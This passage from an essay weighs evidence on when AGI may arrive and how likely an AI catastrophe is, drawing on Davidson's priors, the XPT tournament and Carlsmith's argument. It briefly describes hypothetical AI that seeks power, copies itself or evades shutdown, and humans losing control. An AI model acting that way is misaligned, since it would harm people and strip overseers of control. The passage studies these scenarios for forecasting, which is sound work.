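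Loss alone, however, is a poor guide to abilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the later model could do far more. Most of that progress came from later stages of training, which loss doesn't measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point and publishes Anthropic's loss curve. Now the opposite has happened. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has departed from its old trend while two indices of capability have not. METR researchers suggest, only as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how well they use long answers. Moving an AGI date seven times closer because of the loss figures would be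 a serious mistake.

Others think the new figures reflect one-time events. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of saved-up research at once. If so, the steep fall should end when that research has all been applied. An earlier comment, *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, similarly attributes the faster growth in time horizons to companies quickly expanding a newer kind of training until it matched the scale of pretraining. That would bring the long-run trend forward only once, by less than a year.

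In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread opened in 2024, nostalgebraist doubts the common explanation that AI coding assistants caused Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Nobody credited AI coding assistants for OpenAI's change, since they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic may have adopted the same training method later. On that view, each company has doubled its pace once, and the two doublings don't form a series. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found that METR's published data points also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

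These explanations have different consequences for a forecast. Suppose that some milestone is four years away at the old pace:

| What happens to the pace | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|
| One jump worth a year of progress, then the old pace | 3 years |
| The pace doubles once and stays there | 2 years |
| The pace doubles now and again after a year | 1.5 years |

Only the first row involves a return to the old trend, which Todd half expected in early 2025. Nostalgebraist's explanation belongs in the second row. If correct, it would weaken the claim that AI is already driving its own improvement. It would weaken the case for the AI Futures Project's dates less than it might seem, because one of the project's simplest methods assumes no further acceleration and still gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027.

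Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues for the third row. If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers' own work by much more, because computing power for experiments also limits progress. She guesses that their work is about ten times faster, close to the twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally report. Better AI would then speed them up further, but she explains that this might not compound, because new ideas get harder to find and the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though this is weaker than evidence that acceleration will continue.

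For now, a lasting change of pace seems to me the best supported of the three possibilities. The 2024 acceleration has held for over two years, while the evidence for compounding comes mostly from one company over one year. I would still give the other two real weight.

### From test scores to AGI

Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores don't guarantee accurate forecasts of AGI. METR's researchers have begun testing AI on work that is harder to grade. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the weaker results. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, and models were worse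 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that AI's time horizons are far shorter on real work than benchmarks suggest. He compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. His central estimates were about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data and 9 minutes from Google's, so the extrapolated horizon was 133 and 177 times as long, respectively.

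The size of this gap depends partly on the 80% threshold. If 15% of real tasks are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, AI has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so the measured horizon may be very short even for a capable system. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is well ahead of the two companies he studied. But impossible or vague tasks alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. If an AGI forecast assumes that benchmark results carry over directly to jobs, readers have good reason to move it later, even if they accept the benchmark forecast.

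None of these scores tests a forecast of catastrophe. In the XPT data, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so the results favour neither high nor low estimates. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

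## Which past cases bear on when AGI will arrive

The forty-year base rate in earlier examples was only an illustration. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to find a real one in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded AI research, and has since learned only how much effort people put into AI each year and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson asked when this person should expect AGI, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

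His central estimate, as of the end of 2020, was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. He found anything from 1% to 18% plausible for 2036, mostly because he wasn't sure which past cases to use.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Davidson started from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for events with no useful record. Laplace's example was the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. The rule assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

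1 / (*n* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession counts one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before the first real trial. If each year after 1956 is a trial, there will have been 70 failures by the end of 2026. The chance of AGI in 2027 is then 1 in 72, and the chance over the next ten years is 1 − 71/81, or about 12%.

The rule works badly at the start. It implies that the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. If they had counted months as trials instead of years, the ten-year figure would have been 99%.

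Replying to readers of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post about his work, Davidson explains that a forecaster who thought early success less likely in 1956 can end up thinking AGI more likely now. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gives a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise follows Laplace's rule, which starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year. Because the rule made early success so likely, the lack of AGI by 2020 leaves this forecaster more than 90% sure that it is impossible, with only a 1.6% chance that it arrives by 2036. Starting with a 1% chance of success in the first year would raise the 2036 figure to 6.3%.

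### Starting from a lower chance

Davidson's version lets the forecaster choose the starting assumptions. The first-trial probability is the chance of success in the first trial, which Laplace's rule fixes at 50%. The number of virtual successes, the imaginary successes counted before the first trial, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N*, and there have been *n* failures and *v* virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

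1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

Someone who starts with a 1 in 100 estimate of the chance of success per trial and then sees 100 failures lowers it to 1 in 200 if the prior has one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 if it has ten. Davidson thought the drop to 1 in 110 was too small, and used one virtual success for most of his calculations.

His central first-trial probability is 1/300. With one virtual success, this amounts to starting in 1956 with one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures. Seventy real failures bring the failures to 369, so the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1 in 370. The chance that every year from 2027 to 2036 fails is

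369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

The chance of AGI within those ten years is therefore 1 − 369/379, or about 2.6%.

The seventy years of failure lowered the yearly chance of AGI only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, a smaller effect than people often assume. Davidson concludes that failure so far can justify lowering a high estimate but not holding a very low one. On this evidence alone, someone in 2020 could put the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% only if they would have thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take centuries.

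The starting year also matters little if the first-trial probability is low. By about 2000, a large project could afford computing power comparable to a human brain's. Starting the count then instead of in 1956 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8% if the first-trial probability is 1/300, and from 12% to 19% if it is 1/50.

### Counting effort instead of years

Far more people work on AI now than in 1970, so a year is a crude unit of effort. In Davidson's second version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total time researchers have spent on AI. He assumed that his calendar-year figures suited a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year. If research effort grew at that rate, each year would contain about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field, and the chance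 of AGI by 2036, estimated from the end of 2020, would rise from 4% to 8%. The same calculation from the end of 2026 gives about 5% for the next ten years, compared with 2.6% when each trial is a calendar year.

In the third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system so far. Davidson expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036, and spending on the largest training run to rise from about $4.6 million, the estimated cost of OpenAI's GPT-3, to between $100 million and $100 billion. Under his central assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% with the lower spending and 13% with the higher. Those amounts would buy about 2,000 times and 2 million times the computing power used to train GPT-3, so each tenfold increase in computing power adds roughly two percentage points.

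The table gives his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The central 15% for computing power is above both the 7% and the 13% because Davidson also considered biology. He made comparisons with the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 30 and with all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. He admitted that this departed somewhat from the spirit of the exercise, and the 15% is only partly an outside view.

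Companies have since spent faster than his lower spending scenario assumed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so the industry reached that figure at least thirteen years early. In this framework, the extra spending means more trials by 2036, but also more trials that have already failed.

### Four classes for the first-trial probability

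Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of the method, stresses that the forecasts depend heavily on the first-trial probability. Davidson used four classes of past cases to estimate that probability and called all the resulting arguments fairly weak. The next table converts his figures into forecasts from the end of 2026, counting years as trials with one virtual success. Under those assumptions, a first-trial probability of 1/*N* gives a median wait of *N* + 69 years.

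| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI in the next ten years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious research goals, optimistic | 1/50 | 7.8% | 119 years |
| Ambitious research goals, conservative | 1/300 | 2.6% | 369 years |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | At most 1/130 | At most 4.8% | At least 199 years |
| High-impact technologies now in development | At most 1/100 | At most 5.6% | At least 169 years |
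| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 4.0% | 239 years |

Davidson considered ambitious research goals the most relevant class, since a serious scientific field is trying to build AGI and most experts think it is possible. He listed 11 major achievements, which took a median of 75 years. Counting 75 years from 1956 would put AGI in 2031. But the list leaves out projects that failed. AGI research has already lasted 70 years, and about half of the achievements took longer than 75, so even a reader who trusted the list should expect a date later than 2031. Davidson tried to allow for the missing failures in his conservative figure of 1/300, though he had no good data on how many there were.

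Technologies that transformed work and society set an upper limit on the chance that AGI arrives in any given year, because AGI would be one of them and can't be more likely than the arrival of any technology in that group. Davidson assumed that history contains two such developments and that they are more likely when technology is advancing quickly, which gives a limit of 1/130 a year. With only two cases, adding or removing one changes the limit a great deal. He also acknowledged that no past development may have been as large as AGI would be.

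We can check the method against high-impact technologies now in development. If scientists were trying to build ten of them and each had a high first-trial probability, we should expect several to arrive every decade, which seems wrong. Davidson expected fewer than 0.5 to arrive in ten years, which limits the first-trial probability to about 1/100. Lowering his guess to 0.25 lowers the limit to 1/300, and he put little trust in either number.

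Mathematical conjectures have the best data. AI Impacts found that a notable unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in the next year of research. Davidson thought this class the least informative, because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. The rate is now also a poor guide to progress in mathematics itself, because it comes from years when only people worked on open problems, and AI solved hundreds of them in 2026.

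### Economic history and earlier predictions

Robin Hanson inferred from past jumps in economic growth that another was perhaps already due. A later model, reviewed by Epoch AI, builds on his work by estimating how many times the economy doubles between jumps. It gives transformative AI a 3% chance by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 21% by 2100, much lower than Hanson's reading suggests. Because there have been so few jumps, the result depends on the assumed distribution of waiting times, and a distribution that allows for very long waits gives later dates. A forecaster also has to judge whether AI would cause the next jump.

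Extrapolating world output can give a much earlier date. In 2020 the economist David Roodman fitted a curve to estimates of output over the past 12,000 years, during which growth tended to speed up as the economy got larger. If the next doubling takes 20 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before (10, 5, 2.5 and so on), infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. Roodman's curve reached infinity in about 2047. Output can't become infinite, so at most the date suggests that growth will become far faster than anything people have seen. Something other than AGI might cause such growth.

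Such curves can also fail completely. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade of their paper. Growth in the richest economies has not accelerated recently either. Davidson notes that American output per person has grown at a very steady rate for 150 years, which is a reason to doubt that explosive growth is coming.

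The last class is earlier predictions of human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predicted dates for a 2012 study. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away, and experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts. A forecaster who took the middle of that range as the base rate would predict AGI in about 2046.

The failed predictions in this record add little evidence about when AGI will arrive beyond the 70 years without AGI that Davidson's method already counts. Until AGI arrives, every prediction whose date has passed must be wrong, whether AGI is a year or a century away. This weakens the more usual argument from the record, that current predictions will probably fail because past ones did. The record is more useful for judging forecasters. Large past errors are a reason to give a new forecast a smaller shrinkage weight, unless the new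 forecaster has much better evidence.

An outside view can thus support a date in the 2040s or one several centuries away. In Epoch AI's review, the outside-view models gave medians after 2100, later than those of the inside-view models. But the review left out Roodman's work because that work contained no explicit AI forecast, so it makes outside views look more uniformly late than they are.

### What the prior leaves out

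Davidson deliberately ignored what AI systems can do, how quickly they are improving and when experts expect AGI. He meant his figures as a starting point, so someone who begins at 5% can then raise or lower that number based on the evidence he left out. He wrote that readers should rely on his figures less if they are confident in that evidence. As an example, he said a prior of this kind is useless for predicting when the next iPhone will be released once the date is public.

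In 2021, the evidence left out of Davidson's estimate mostly made AGI in the next few years less likely, because the best systems were far from it. Davidson calculated that ruling out AGI through 2025 would cut his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%, and ruling it out through 2028 would cut it to about 4%. A forecaster who applied his 2021 assumptions mechanically at the end of 2026 would therefore estimate a little over 4%.

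That would be a mistake, because the missing evidence now includes AI that does a large share of programming and has solved famous mathematical problems. One way to include this evidence is to remove the waiting times it rules out. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, 79% of the prior probability is on waits of more than a century. The next table removes the longest waits and rescales the remaining probabilities.

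| Waits that the evidence rules out | AGI in ten years, starting from 1/300 | AGI in ten years, starting from 1/50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 7.8% |
| More than 100 years | 12% | 17% |
| More than 50 years | 22% | 26% |
| More than 20 years | 51% | 54% |

The two columns differ by a factor of three in the first row and hardly at all in the last. The choice of reference class matters a great deal to someone who knows nothing about modern AI, but much less to someone who can set a latest plausible date. Today's systems make a wait of more than a century hard to believe, but a wait of 30 or 40 years is much harder to rule out because AI may do far worse at real jobs than on tests, and none of these classes can settle that. Davidson recommends a different kind of distribution when AGI will almost certainly have arrived by a particular date.

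Some good forecasters have already moved away from this kind of prior. Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting contests, made an AGI forecast in 2022 and later moved its dates substantially earlier. Epoch AI attributes much of the change to a shift from outside-view models to inside-view ones. Davidson's own later work also uses evidence about the technology. In his economic model of AI development, AI does all human cognitive work by about 2040.

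One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* on the forum LessWrong objected to the prior itself and called the result "useless". The reader doubted that anyone could identify a "first trial" at building AGI, let alone give it a sensible probability. Davidson had tested part of this objection by modelling AGI as two separate achievements that must both succeed. When he kept the overall chance of success in the first century the same, the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4%, because the new model moves probability from the earliest years to later ones. The estimate is therefore not very sensitive to treating AGI as a single achievement, but the first-trial probability remains a matter of judgment.

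Hanson reviewed the work before its publication. His *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) begins by contrasting papers that state their assumptions at the start with papers that scatter them throughout. The complaint is partly fair, because Davidson explains much of his reasoning about the reference classes in separate documents. An academic reviewer objected to expressing deep uncertainty as a single probability. Someone would give heads a 50% chance both for a coin they know is fair and for a coin they know nothing about, but a few flips should change the second estimate much more. The headline 8% doesn't reflect this difference, though the number of virtual successes partly does.

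Davidson has also conceded that hindsight may have affected his numbers. He already knew that AGI had not arrived when he chose his range for the first-trial probability, 1/1000 to 1/100. If that knowledge led him to choose lower values, his method counted the same failures twice, and his estimates were too low.

### One date, three classes

Scott Alexander gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, eight years from now. That target is somewhat easier than AGI as Davidson defines it, but close enough to compare. The table shows the eight years shrunk towards three base rates by averaging the logarithms of the waiting times, with a weight of either 0.5 or 0.8 on Alexander's estimate.

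| Reference class | Base rate from 2026 | Weight of 0.5 | Weight of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious research goals, conservative | 369 years | 2080 | 2043 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 239 years | 2070 | 2042 |
| Extrapolated world output | 21 years | 2039 | 2036 |

The choice of class changes the date by 41 years at a weight of 0.5, but by only seven at 0.8. Disagreements about how to read a single class can matter as much as disagreements between classes. For example, at a weight of 0.5, the optimistic figure for ambitious research goals gives a date of 2057, which is 23 years earlier than the conservative figure gives.

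Shrinking the median also makes the result depend heavily on the far future, because the base rates of 369 and 239 years come from distributions with very long tails. Someone planning for the next eight years can instead shrink the probability of AGI by 2034. The conservative research-goals prior puts that probability at 2.1%, and the mathematical one puts it at 3.2%. Averaging each with Alexander's 50% in log odds gives about 13% and 15%. The choice between these two classes therefore barely changes the probability of AGI within the planning period, even though it moves the shrunk median by ten years.

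## Which past cases bear on the chance of an AI catastrophe

A forecaster can estimate a base rate for the arrival of AGI from other inventions that arrived, but there are no past cases of human extinction to use, because nobody would be left to record one. Forecasts of extinction also give almost no feedback. Extinction would leave nobody to score them, and survival to 2100 would favour a risk estimate of 0.1% over one of 10% by only 1.1 to 1 (0.999 divided by 0.9).

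### How far apart the forecasters are

Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median estimates from the XPT.

| Event | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humans within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI kills over 10% of humans within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 humans alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
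| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 humans alive | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The two groups disagree mostly about whether a catastrophe will happen, and roughly agree on how likely one would be to lead to extinction. Dividing their extinction figures for 2100 by their catastrophe figures gives 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts.

Months of debate hardly moved either side, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, people who gave high estimates of AI risk also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. This suggests that each estimate partly reflects a general view of how fragile the world is, and shrinkage could correct for that in both low and high estimates. The experts may also be an unusual sample. Commenters on the announcement note that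 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement.

Nobody can score forecasts for 2100 yet, so the organisers also asked participants to predict one another's answers. Those who did this best gave lower risks. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts. But the top fifth of experts was only five people, and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

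Estimates outside the tournament vary even more. Hadshar lists estimates of 0.0005% by 2120 from James Fodor, 1.9% by 2100 from Metaculus, 5% by 2070 from Joseph Carlsmith and 10% by 2120 from Toby Ord, though they define the event differently. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad.

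The superforecasters' 2022 figures are probably too low by their own reasoning, because expectations about AGI have changed. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters whose median for extinction by 2100 was 0.225% raised it to 1% on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. Those answers imply at most a 22.5% chance of AGI by 2070. LEAP's superforecasters more recently gave answers that imply a 40% chance by 2047 (half of their 80% for this century). If the risk given AGI is 1%, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 should be at least 0.4%. This is only a rough guide, since the two surveys questioned different panels and defined AGI differently.

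### What would change their minds

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant 31.

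The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates cited policymakers' growing attention as the reason. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their estimates. The table gives each group's median probability for some of these events, followed by its median risk estimate if the event happens and if it doesn't.

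| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / no | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 23% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 17% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 20% | 6% / 32% |
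| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 19% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical way to make AI pursue the goals people intend | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 5% | 2% / 24% |

Answering the first question would bring the two sides closer than answering any other, but it would narrow a typical pair's 23-point gap by only about one percentage point on average. Most of that would come from the concerned participant lowering their estimate if evaluators found nothing. If evaluators found these abilities, the pair's estimates would move further apart in percentage points, to 30.5% and 0.22%.

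Each group would learn most if its own allies changed their minds. The median sceptic wouldn't move if the safety researchers became less worried. The answers to several often-debated questions, including whether economic growth speeds up and whether AI testing becomes compulsory, made no difference to the median member of either group. Events before 2030 are therefore unlikely to settle the disagreement.

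Much of the disagreement between the two groups concerns timing. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being. The sceptics gave these a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Spread evenly, 30% over a thousand years is about 3.5% per century, so the sceptics' 0.12% doesn't mean they consider AI safe.

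Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with risk estimates in the XPT, so readers can't use it to choose between the superforecasters and the experts. This weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters on extinction because of their record, and for trusting the experts because they did better on AI benchmarks. But a real link between skill and views on risk would be hard to detect, because the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The lack of correlation therefore doesn't show that the high and low estimates are equally good.

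### Humanity's survival so far

The sceptics gave some weight to the fact that humanity has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, work out what this record implies. If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is

e^(−*μt*)

If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, our species would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 would have given it a 10% chance. The genus *Homo*, which includes humans and their close relatives, is about two million years old, and a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000 would have given it a 10% chance of lasting that long. Over the 74 years to the end of 2100, these yearly risks add up to about 0.5%, 0.09% and 0.009%,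 respectively.

One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. If a thousand planets each had a young species with a 99.9% chance of dying out before it learned to read fossils, on average one species would survive. Its scientists would find an unbroken record of survival and might conclude that their planet was safe, because they couldn't see the other 999. Statisticians call this an observation selection effect.

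Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that the effect is usually small. Suppose that a species typically goes extinct after 1,000 years, and that developing science takes a million years on average but can happen early by luck. Nearly all the species that develop science before going extinct will have done so quickly, so they will look back on a record of about 1,000 years, not 200,000. In this model the correction at most doubles the bounds, changing 1 in 87,000, for example, to about 1 in 53,000. The record is uninformative only if developing science takes a nearly fixed time of almost 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that implausible, since few biological or cultural changes take a fixed amount of time.

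Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper bound on natural extinction risk is the best-supported number in the debate, but it doesn't cover AI. They excluded man-made dangers because our ancestors never faced them, so a sceptic can use the bound to dismiss a 5% forecast for asteroids but not for AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report from Seth Baum's work that the bound may be too low even for natural dangers, because modern civilisation has weaknesses that earlier humans didn't.

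### Dangerous technologies and failed warnings

No technology has caused human extinction, but we have lived with the most dangerous ones for only a short time. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. The method that gave 1 in 87,000 for natural risks gives an upper bound of 2.8% a year for these weapons, which compounds to 88% by 2100. The bound is this weak mainly because the record is so short. Observation selection matters less, because people could already keep records in 1945.

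Someone could count technologies instead of years. By Laplace's rule, the risk from the next one is 14% after five technologies without a catastrophe, 1% after 100, and 0.1% after 1,000. The five might include nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, while a list of 1,000 would have to include many inventions that nobody thought could end the world. Even the technologies on the short list could still cause a catastrophe, as nuclear weapons might. I would use 1% as a rough figure for this class, with an uncertainty of at least a factor of ten in either direction.

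Before one particle collider opened, some people feared that it might destroy the Earth. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite estimates of that risk ranging from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100,000. The researchers who made these estimates could point out that cosmic rays had been producing more energetic collisions for billions of years without harm, but there is no comparable natural evidence about advanced AI.

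Past predictions of doom are a related class. Paul and Anne Ehrlich warned that population growth might bring down civilisation, but researchers increasingly expect the world's population to peak this century. One sceptic in the collaboration mentioned the year 2000 bug, a fault that many people expected to crash computers worldwide. But programmers fixed much of the faulty software beforehand, so the lack of a disaster doesn't prove the warning was wrong.

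Every past prediction of human extinction has failed, which is unsurprising because nobody would be alive to observe a success. The number of warnings is more informative. If there had been 50 serious warnings and each had a 10% chance of coming true, humanity would have had only a 0.5% chance of surviving them all. If each had a 1% chance, the chance of survival would have been 61%. This record is therefore evidence against a typical risk of 10% per warning, but it does little to distinguish 1% from one in a million.

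This problem largely disappears for catastrophes that leave survivors. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, so even one of the worst disasters of the last century fell short of the XPT's 10% threshold.

### Species that met a more capable one

The concerned group preferred a different reference class, animals that died out after humans arrived. Palaeontologists estimate that during and after the late Ice Age, about 20% of large mammal groups disappeared in Africa, about 70% in North America, and more than 80% in South America and Australia. They still disagree about how much of this humans caused, because the climate was changing too. All the other human species have also died out since ours began to spread.

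These percentages depend on which animals are in the class. Among all mammal species, only 1–2% have gone extinct since 1500. Large animals that breed slowly were the most vulnerable, while rats did well. Humans also breed slowly, but like rats we are numerous and widespread, with eight billion of us across every continent. One sceptic similarly pointed out that people kill cockroaches indoors, but nobody has tried to kill them all.

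If North America lost 70% of its large mammals over roughly 3,000 years, the rate was about 4% per century. AI might act much faster than prehistoric hunters, so a century may be the wrong unit. On the other hand, people design AI and can test it before using it and switch it off, while mammoths had no such control over humans. This reference class is therefore most relevant to a world in which people have already lost control of a more capable AI, and it offers little help in estimating whether that will happen.

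One of the six people who lowered their estimates, a member of the concerned group, did so after learning more about how often other species had died out after humans appeared, which made this class seem less alarming. Still, it is the only one of the four classes in which a less capable species met a more capable one, and I don't think a reader can reasonably ignore it.

### Are the high estimates inflated?

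The philosopher David Thorstad, who put the risk at one in five million, thinks that people who write about existential risk exaggerate it. In a series of blog posts, he argues that the evidence doesn't support published figures for several dangers, including climate change and engineered disease.

Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from engineered pathogens at about 1 in 30 over the next century. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from them by 2100 at 0.01%, more than 300 times lower. Existential catastrophe includes more than extinction, but that probably explains only part of the difference. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also cite specialists who consider extinction from an engineered disease extremely unlikely, though not impossible. If Ord's estimate for pathogens is too high, that is some reason to expect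 that his 10% estimate for AI is too high as well.

Carlsmith's 2021 report makes the best-known case that the argument itself justifies a high number. He broke the risk by 2070 into six steps:

1. People can build AI that plans and acts strategically, at an affordable cost (65%).
2. They have strong incentives to build and use it (80%).
3. AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that does but still looks attractive to use (40%).
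4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage, such as more than $1 trillion (65%).
5. This grows until humans have permanently lost control (40%).
6. That loss of control is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and together they give about 5%, the figure that he later more than doubled.

His six probabilities have a geometric mean of about 61%, which is the single value that would give the same product if used for every step. To reach Thorstad's one in five million with the same steps, that mean would have to be below 8%. Justifying a number that low would take good reasons to think that several of the steps are very unlikely, not just uncertainty about every step.

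The sceptics in the collaboration distrusted arguments of this form. They said many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and the concerned group replied that many things would have to go right for it to survive. With five steps at even odds, the first argument gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives 97%. The answer depends on what happens if nobody does anything special, which neither list of steps can establish. Carlsmith tries to estimate this in his third step, but his 40% is a judgment that isn't based on any observed frequency. His breakdown helps readers find where they disagree with him, but it doesn't make the final number much more reliable than its weakest step.

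### Judging very small probabilities

People's answers to questions about tiny risks can change greatly with the wording. The institute also surveyed members of the public about extinction, and their estimates were six orders of magnitude lower when it asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. A drop of that size would turn 1% into 1 in 100 million.

Commenting on the institute's announcement, one reader suggested that percentages make people think of numbers between 1 and 99, while odds remind them of lotteries. Another suspected that examples of very unlikely events had a larger effect. An institute employee, speaking personally, expected experts and superforecasters to be less sensitive to wording than the public. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still change an estimate by a factor of 1,000.

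In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains." In another example, from the collaboration, the concerned group spent ten minutes estimating the risk of existential catastrophe if AI kills growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. Their median estimate was 37%. When they spent an hour on a similar question, it was 17%.

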